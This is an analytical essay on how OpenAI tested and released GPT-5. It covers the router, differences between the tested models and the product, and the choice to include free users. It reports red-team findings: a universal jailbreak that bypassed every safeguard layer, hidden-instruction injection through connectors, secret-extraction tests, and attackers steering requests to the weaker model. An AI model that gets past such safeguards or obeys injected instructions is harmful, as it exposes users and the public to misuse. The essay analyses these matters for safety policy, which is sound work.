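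The router could also send a question to the reasoning model without the user asking it to. These automatic switches did not count towards Plus subscribers' weekly limit, according to ITC.ua's *OpenAI reveals limits on GPT-5 in ChatGPT for the free version*. It is unclear whether they counted towards free users' limit of one reasoning message a day, so free users may have been able to get more reasoning than that limit suggests.

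Free users had access to a reasoning model before GPT-5. OpenAI opened o3-mini, a small reasoning model, to free accounts on 31 January 2025. Some coverage, including Barrett (2025) in *OpenAI's GPT-5 is here*, wrongly treated GPT-5 as their first. But to use o3-mini, users had to pick "Think Longer" from the prompt bar, and most free users didn't know that more capable models existed, according to Engadget's *GPT-5 is here and it's free for everyone*. GPT-5 gave them a stronger reasoning model and a router that could select it for them.

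On 10 August, Altman wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Altman's figures are shares of users, so a person who asked the fast model nine questions and the reasoning model one would count as a reasoning user. The reasoning models' share of free users' messages was therefore probably lower than 7%. Altman also didn't separate gpt-5-thinking from its mini version. The figures date from the first days of the rollout, and Beebom's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Makes It Free for All ChatGPT Users* reported that full reasoning would reach free users gradually, so the share may have risen later. On a typical day that week, about 93% of free users did not use the kind of model that most of the safety testing covered.

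OpenAI began allowing free users unlimited text messages in August 2026. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that thinking mode has no separate limit either, unless the user combines it with files or other tools.

### Where the tests were stricter than ordinary use

Testing gpt-5-thinking was the cautious choice for dangerous capabilities, because if the reasoning model can't attack a defended network, the fast model is very unlikely to do so. The stronger model doesn't always score higher, however. OpenAI tested both gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, and found that the mini model did better at simulated hacking.

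OpenAI also ran all its Preparedness tests at maximum verbosity, the setting for the longest answers. Developers could not select this setting, as even the API's "high" option was lower. Longer answers have more room for the practical details that graders look for, so this probably made the biology tests stricter than they would have been at normal verbosity.

OpenAI warns that verbosity can change scores but doesn't say in which direction. The 74.9% software engineering score it announced for GPT-5 at launch was measured at medium verbosity, so it isn't strictly comparable with the system card's results. High verbosity doesn't guarantee that a model will persist at a task, since gpt-5-thinking's hacking solutions were typically shorter than the mini model's even at maximum verbosity.

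A later change widened the gap between the tests and the product. On 17 September, OpenAI let paying users choose how long GPT-5 Thinking reasons before it answers. The new default, "Standard", gave Plus subscribers less reasoning time than the default at launch, which OpenAI renamed "Extended". OpenAI had run at least some of its tests, such as replicating research papers, at high reasoning effort.

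Because of all these differences, the tests show more of what the model could do than most users would see. That makes them useful for judging the worst case, which is the framework's focus, but they give little information about whether a weaker model will refuse.

### Models with thinner test records

A finding that gpt-5-thinking lacks a dangerous skill is usually reassuring about a less capable model as well. Good behaviour doesn't carry over in the same way, because a weaker model can be easier to manipulate. The table shows which models had results in the system card:

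| Test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-main-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content and known jailbreaks | Yes | In an appendix | Yes | In an appendix |
| Sycophancy | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Refusing biologists' difficult prompts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deception | Yes | No | No | No |
| METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Pattern Labs | Yes | No | No | No |

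The most important gap concerns gpt-5-main, because it answered most questions. OpenAI tested its everyday behaviour, and some of the results were poor. One little-noticed result concerned the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should obey OpenAI's instructions over a developer's, and a developer's over a user's. In one test, a user tries to extract a secret that the model has been told to protect. In another, the user tries to make it write "access granted" without meeting a secret condition. OpenAI noted that gpt-5-main had got worse at these tests and promised to fix this after release.

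No published result shows how gpt-5-main, the fast model, handled the biologists' attacks, and the monitoring OpenAI described did not cover it. The biological safety case for gpt-5-main therefore relied on the assumption that it was not capable enough to pose a meaningful risk. Later evidence supported that assumption.

The mini models had a larger role than their placement in an appendix suggests. ChatGPT switched free users to a mini model after ten messages within five hours, often in the middle of a conversation. People who talk to ChatGPT for hours are among the most likely to reach that limit, and OpenAI later found that its models handle distress worst in long conversations. But it published no sycophancy score for either mini model. The mini models may also have been less resistant to misuse than the larger models, since NBC News later found one far easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.

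gpt-5-thinking-pro was missing from most of the tests for a different reason. Except in biology, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking's safety results as "strong proxies" for it.

Using the standard setting's test results for the pro setting is reasonable for refusals, since the underlying model is the same. It is less clearly reasonable for hacking, where more computation might help. However, OpenAI's main hacking measure allowed models 12 attempts at each challenge. If the pro setting works by making several attempts and choosing the best, that measure already captures much of its advantage. OpenAI sold the pro setting only to Pro and Team subscribers, so this gap is almost irrelevant to the release to free users.

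### Versions from before and after the launch

Outside testers need weeks, and OpenAI was still changing the model while they worked. SecureBio tested two versions, from 25 and 12 days before the release. A minority of the testing that compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on bioweapons questions used earlier versions. OpenAI's check for deception in realistic conversations used a "near-final" version.

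A gap of a few weeks between the tested and released models probably made little difference to their knowledge of biology. SecureBio's odd finding that the unrestricted version scored lower creates more uncertainty than the gap does. Updates can more easily change which requests a model refuses. In early June 2025, OpenAI released a new version of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of its answers, then withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The update had apparently affected safety, and OpenAI discovered this only once people were using the model. The episode also shows that OpenAI could detect and reverse such a change quickly, at least when it triggered the company's monitors.

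GPT-5 also kept changing. Users complained that its default personality was too reserved, and on 15 August, eight days after the launch, OpenAI made it warmer. Warmth can easily turn into flattery, so OpenAI repeated the sycophancy tests from the system card and reported no increase. It gave no other safety results when it announced the change. The fast model that most people used that autumn was therefore different from the one in the system card. GPT-5 stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.

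### The router

OpenAI published no safety test of the router, the one component that was new to everyone who used GPT-5 in ChatGPT. It also disclosed little about how the router works, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists its architecture among the things OpenAI kept private. The training signals OpenAI names reward useful answers, and none directly rewards sending a risky question to the model that would handle it more safely.

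OpenAI says it tested the whole system "end-to-end directly in the final product". One published result clearly comes from such testing. Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to plant hidden instructions through ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email. They reported 47 findings. OpenAI considered ten of them notable and fixed some of the problems before release. But the published biology campaigns targeted gpt-5-thinking directly, so they didn't show where the router would have sent the same questions. This matters less for developers, who choose their model through the API and so got roughly what the API testers attacked.

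The router affects safety because the two main models differ so much. On jailbroken requests about nonviolent crime, for example, the failure rate was 6.6% for gpt-5-main and 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. If the router sends a share *q* of such requests to the fast model, the failure rate for the whole system is

6.6% × *q* + 0.5% × (1 − *q*)

The failure rate users faced would be 1.1% if a tenth of the requests went to the fast model and 6.0% if nine-tenths did. OpenAI published both models' failure rates but not the share of requests that went to each, so nobody outside the company could calculate the actual rate. OpenAI could have measured that share by sending its existing test prompts through ChatGPT and recording which model answered.

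An attacker could also influence *q*. Asking the model to "think hard" favours the reasoning model, and a short, simple question presumably favours the fast one. From 12 August, an attacker could choose directly from a menu with "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" options. OpenAI added the menu after users complained that the routing was opaque and unreliable, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

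The router had also failed on its first day. Altman wrote on 8 August that the "autoswitcher" had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (full post in Willison, 2025). This suggests that the fast model was answering questions meant for the reasoning model. That would have reduced the risk from expert-level knowledge but given more people the model that was easier to jailbreak. OpenAI did not report any effect on safety.

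In the same post, Altman announced changes to the "decision boundary", the point at which the router switches models. Even if OpenAI had tested the router before launch, the results would have applied only to a version that lasted a day. A useful test would have had to run continuously, as OpenAI's monitoring does.

Within weeks OpenAI was using the router as a safeguard, sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. After retraining the fast model, now called GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI judged that it handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model. So on 3 October the router began sending them to GPT-5 Instant, which answers sooner, if the user had chosen Auto or a model without reasoning. Both decisions were defensible when OpenAI made them, but they depended on knowing which model was safer for these conversations.

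Automatic switching to a reasoning model lasted about four months for free users. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed it from the free tier and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant the default, saying it wanted "to maximize choice". Free users could still select the reasoning model themselves, as they could before GPT-5.

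## The arguments for and against releasing to everyone at once

OpenAI never explained in one place why GPT-5 should go to free and paying users at the same time. Its published statements imply an argument with five premises:

- GPT-5 added little danger beyond o3, which was already on sale.
- GPT-5 had stronger safeguards than o3.
- Outside testers found no severe risk from the model acting on its own.
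- Wide use reveals faults that tests miss.
- OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

A slower release would also have kept GPT-5's improvements from free users for longer. Altman wrote that OpenAI had mainly aimed for practical usefulness and mass affordability, and that more than a billion people would benefit, since most of the world had only used models like GPT-4o. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning matched or beat experts on about half the tasks in an internal set covering more than 40 occupations.

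### Iterative deployment

OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from how people use each one. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, to arrive in a single jump. On that view, developers should treat present systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI says this is why it at first withheld its 2019 model GPT-2. It now expects continuous progress, in which developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

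Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, an approach that already resembled iterative deployment. Brundage also argued that the new statement tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the statement strong given its assumptions, but disagreed strongly with several of them.

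Brundage's criticism applies to only part of the GPT-5 decision. OpenAI applied safeguards against biological risks without waiting for proof of danger. But it released the model even though it had no mature test of how the model responds to users in distress.

Iterative deployment also doesn't require a company to release a model to everyone. OpenAI says in its statement that it may test risky models in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users. The policy supports letting some people use GPT-5, but doesn't determine how many should get it on the first day.

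### How much danger GPT-5 added

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do. By this measure, GPT-5's biological knowledge added little, because SecureBio found it about as capable as o3. xAI's Grok 4 scored in the same range. Earlier that week, OpenAI had released gpt-oss, a weaker model that people can run without monitoring. Someone GPT-5 refused to help could therefore try other systems.

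However, OpenAI had never shown that o3 was safe, as AI Lab Watch objected when the company released ChatGPT agent. If o3 could already help a novice make a weapon, a slightly better model could too. Comparing each model only with the last one also hides gradual increases in risk. If each release were 5% riskier than the one before, ten releases would raise the risk by 63%, though no single step would look alarming. Rival companies can make this worse by citing one another's models as the baseline.

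OpenAI's comparisons with o3 are also incomplete for free users, who did not have o3. They had GPT-4o and a small reasoning model that most of them didn't know about, so gpt-5-thinking was a larger change for them than those comparisons suggest.

OpenAI could reply that anyone planning an attack over several months can afford $20 a month. That is convincing about committed attackers, but less so about someone who starts out curious and becomes serious later, or who fears that a payment card would identify them.

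### Stronger safeguards with a known hole

gpt-5-thinking gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as o3 on difficult biology prompts, and a monitor checked its answers. GPT-5 also replaced o3 as the default for ChatGPT users who were logged in. A delay would therefore have left subscribers with a model that knew about as much biology but refused less reliably. This is one of OpenAI's best arguments for releasing GPT-5 promptly.

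But OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards, and better safeguards may still be insufficient. In June 2025, OpenAI indicated that it would not release a model until it was satisfied that it had mitigated the biological risks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-5 while still patching a jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards.

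OpenAI argued that anyone developing a persistent jailbreak would eventually be banned. Writing about ChatGPT agent, which used the same monitor, AI Lab Watch said OpenAI's "shakiest" assumption was that users could not persistently jailbreak the system. It also doubted that bans would work, because banned users could open other accounts.

OpenAI could also have strengthened o3's safeguards without releasing GPT-5, since it had already given o3 early versions of the new protections. o3's remaining weaknesses were therefore partly OpenAI's choice. They were a reason to repair or replace o3 quickly, but OpenAI could have replaced it for subscribers without giving gpt-5-thinking to free accounts.

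### Risks that exist before a release

METR's reassuring findings on autonomy bear more on whether OpenAI should have built and used GPT-5 than on who should have received it.

In an earlier essay, METR compared testing AI models before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Such tests work well when a product mainly endangers its customers. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before its release, for example if the company's own staff misuse it. METR therefore recommended that companies test models before widespread internal use, secure the weights and disclose how they manage these risks. It still considered tests before release necessary to prevent misuse by outsiders.

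OpenAI published little evidence of how well it protects the model from theft. It listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring of outgoing data and dedicated security teams. It did not say whether these measures met its framework's security standard for a High model, or report any attempt to break them. There may be good reasons to keep such tests secret, but outsiders cannot assess the protection without them.

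### What wide use can teach

Real users behave in ways that testers don't anticipate, and OpenAI learned a lot from them after the launch. But common problems can show up in a small group of users. At the rates OpenAI later estimated, a typical group of 100,000 users would include about 150 people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 70 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

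That would have been enough to find out whether the model often handled these conversations badly. OpenAI lacked a mature test in August, and more users could not have made up for that.

A full release could expose extremely rare faults that a pilot might miss, provided somebody noticed them. Even a pilot with 1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would include 7 million people, enough for a 95% chance of including someone affected by a fault that strikes one user in 2.3 million.

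OpenAI's later experience supports releasing to fewer people first. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole task runs, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. OpenAI said the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, but it found and addressed these failures without a public release.

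Wide use is a poor way to learn about biological attacks, because attackers try to hide what they are doing and the first failure OpenAI notices could be a catastrophe. Having testers attack the model is a much safer way to learn about this risk.

### Whether OpenAI could take it back

OpenAI had shown that it could withdraw a faulty model when it pulled versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini earlier in 2025. It had more control over GPT-5 than over its open-weight gpt-oss models, because people who download open-weight models can keep using them after the developer finds a fault.

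Withdrawing the model stops future answers, but a person who has copied dangerous instructions still has them. It also can't undo harm to someone who has already followed bad medical advice. Nor does it prevent theft of the model's weights, because the company still holds them, as METR points out.

Users can also make it difficult to withdraw a model. OpenAI planned for GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o but reconsidered within about a day after complaints, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users* (2025). This shows how quickly OpenAI can change which models it offers, but also that people may resist losing a model they like, even when the replacement is less sycophantic.

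### How each risk grows with the number of users

Adding free users raises some risks more than others. Harm from biological attacks grows with the number of would-be attackers who get access to the model, and there may be very few among millions of users. Everyday harm grows with ordinary use. The risks of theft and of the model escaping control barely depend on the number of free users.

An example with invented numbers shows how these risks combine. Suppose ChatGPT has 700 million users, 20 million of whom pay, and OpenAI is deciding whether to give the other 680 million access to GPT-5 in the first month. If one user in 10 million wants to make a biological weapon, 68 of the free users do.

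| Risk | Invented assumptions for one month | Effect of including free users |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | GPT-5 raises each would-be attacker's chance of success by one in a million, and an attack seriously harms 100,000 people | 68 × 0.000001 × 100,000 = 6.8 more people harmed |
| Everyday harm | Bad answers seriously harm one free user in a million with the old models, and 20% fewer with GPT-5 | 680,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.2 = 136 fewer people harmed |
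| Theft or loss of control | The chance is the same with or without free users | No change |

Under these assumptions, including free users prevents serious harm to about 129 people on average. But if GPT-5 raised each attacker's chance of success by one in 50,000, the expected harm from attacks would be 136 people, cancelling the benefit. None of the trials of AI help for novices could distinguish between probabilities this small.

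The result also depends on whether GPT-5 reduced everyday harm. If it increased that harm by 20% instead, including free users would seriously harm about 143 more people. OpenAI had good evidence that GPT-5 made fewer factual errors and flattered people less. It had no comparable measurement for people in distress, who could account for much of the serious everyday harm.

The calculation may overstate how much a paid-only release would prevent. If half of the 68 would-be attackers would buy a subscription to get GPT-5, including free users would add only 3.4 expected casualties from attacks. The calculation may also understate the case for caution, because it gives one attack that harms 100,000 people the same weight as 100,000 separate injuries. An attack on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and cause social damage that the total doesn't include.

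### Paying users first

9to5Mac noted that OpenAI's previous rollouts had usually started with the highest-paying customers. ChatGPT agent had gone to subscribers first three weeks earlier. A similar rollout of GPT-5 would have exposed some faults, such as the router's failure on the first day, while fewer people depended on the model. Subscribers' payment details might also have helped OpenAI recognise people who returned after a ban.

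Releasing GPT-5 to paying users first would not have stopped an attacker willing to pay $20 for a subscription. It would also have kept free users on GPT-4o, which was more sycophantic and much worse at answering health questions.

OpenAI could have given everyone gpt-5-main and kept gpt-5-thinking for subscribers during the first weeks. Only gpt-5-thinking carried the High designation, and in the first days about 93% of free users didn't use any reasoning model on a given day, so most free users would have kept most of the immediate benefit. OpenAI could already separate the two, since it said at launch that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free accounts. But without gpt-5-thinking, free users would have gotten worse answers to hard questions, including medical ones.

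### A gradual percentage rollout

OpenAI tried gpt-5-main on some real users before the launch. It measured sycophancy in live use through early A/B tests, which give some people the new version and others the old one, then compare the results. A longer test with 1% of users could also have measured other everyday failures, including how the model treated people in distress, once OpenAI had a definition to work with.

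Such a test is better than comparing paying users with free users, because the groups differ only in the model they receive. But a month-long test would have made the other 99% wait, and many would have had worse answers in the meantime. It would also have been almost useless for measuring biological attacks, because in the invented example, 1% of ChatGPT's users would include fewer than one would-be attacker on average.

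A year later, OpenAI used both kinds of evidence. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm. Live experiments did not show an increase in bad answers, so OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The live result was reassuring, but an experiment can miss a small increase in a rare harm. OpenAI had also started running its safety tests on the lowest reasoning settings, which reflect how most people use ChatGPT.

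### Identity checks for biology

OpenAI told developers that they might have to provide payment or identity information to use gpt-5-thinking through the API, but it announced no similar check for free ChatGPT accounts. It could have required a check only for users who wanted gpt-5-thinking's help with biology, and given those who didn't complete it a general answer from gpt-5-main.

Identity checks would address one of the main weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, which is that OpenAI has difficulty recognising a banned user's next account. They would make it harder to develop a jailbreak on disposable accounts and then use it from a new one. A determined attacker could still borrow or buy an identity, or disguise a biology question so that the classifier missed it.

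The checks would also have burdened students, patients and people with good reasons to stay anonymous. In OpenAI's tests, about a quarter of the conversations that the classifier flagged as biology were about something else, so some people would have had to identify themselves for no reason. OpenAI would have had to store or process sensitive information about many harmless users. Since GPT-5 already withheld detailed dual-use help from everyone, the main gain would have been better enforcement.

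### Waiting for the jailbreak to be fixed

OpenAI could also have waited until it had patched the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak and the institute had confirmed the fix. This would have fixed a known weakness in the system that OpenAI's safety case relied on. The length of the delay is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't said how long the patch took, and it can take a long time to fix a jailbreak without also blocking many harmless questions.

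There are two reasonable objections to waiting. The government testers had kept the jailbreak secret, so ordinary attackers would have had to find it themselves. Fixing it also would not have ruled out others, since the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. A rule against releasing any model with an undiscovered jailbreak would probably prevent all releases.

Neither objection applies to a narrower rule requiring OpenAI to fix the complete bypasses it knows about and have the testers try again before release. If the repair had taken a few days, free users would have lost very little. If it had taken months, OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to release gpt-5-main first, or to release GPT-5 in stages. Waiting would not have protected ChatGPT agent, which was already available with the same monitor and may have had the same weakness.

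### What critics and supporters said

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 less rigorously than its much weaker open-weight models. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had trained it further to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. Adler pointed out that OpenAI had the data to do the same with GPT-5. He suggested that not running this test might be one reason the company had no "definitive evidence" of High capability.

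The different treatment is partly justified, because the test was more relevant to gpt-oss. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, but an attacker using ChatGPT can't retrain GPT-5. Still, OpenAI could have used the test to measure GPT-5's full biology capability, which the ordinary helpful-only version may not have shown. The result could have shown how strong the safeguards needed to be, though it would not have changed the High designation.

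Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, was more positive. She said OpenAI deserved "a bunch of credit" for sharing sensitive information, including the model's chain of thought. She thought this let METR do a more meaningful evaluation than it could for past models, and that there was substantial evidence against a catastrophe through autonomy or loss of control. She was judging the risks METR had studied, which did not include biological misuse by ChatGPT users.

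Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, was concerned about the models OpenAI had not released. OpenAI staff had suggested that the company had more capable models internally, and Altman said it could release "much, much smarter" ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that without transparency requirements, outsiders would know less and less about the most capable systems. Releasing GPT-5 to fewer users would not have addressed this criticism, which was about disclosure.

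Other judgements from that summer concern ChatGPT agent but apply to much of GPT-5's biological safety case. Teran praised OpenAI for taking precautions without definitive evidence and for publishing detailed results, but warned that the real test would be how the protections worked in practice. AI Lab Watch considered OpenAI's work similar in quality to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than all other AI companies', but doubted central parts of the safety case.

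### Whether the law would have required more

The European Union's binding rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5's release, according to the think tank interface. They require developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models create. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. OpenAI signed the code, but the European Commission could not impose fines under these rules until August 2026.

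The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies must estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is under the code. OpenAI's public case for GPT-5 included no estimate of the probability of a biological attack. Any such estimate would have been very uncertain, but giving one would have required the company to state its assumptions.

The code also requires independent outside evaluations, and OpenAI had already commissioned several for GPT-5. A company can skip them if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. This exemption is based on a form of the marginal-risk argument, but it also requires evidence about the older model. It is unclear whether o3 would have qualified, because OpenAI released it before the code existed.

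Companies that sign the code must report serious incidents quickly, within two days for those affecting critical infrastructure, and keep safety records for at least ten years. But according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they only have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is necessary to reduce risks. Regulators may therefore receive information that the public never sees.

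California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would have made less difference to the safety evidence for GPT-5. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card already contained most of this. The law does not require a minimum score, outside testing or approval before release.

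SB 53 would have made OpenAI more accountable for what it published, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also requires companies to regularly summarize the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, which partly addresses METR's concern about dangers before release. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Harm to users in distress would fall below that threshold, even if it happened to many people in separate conversations.
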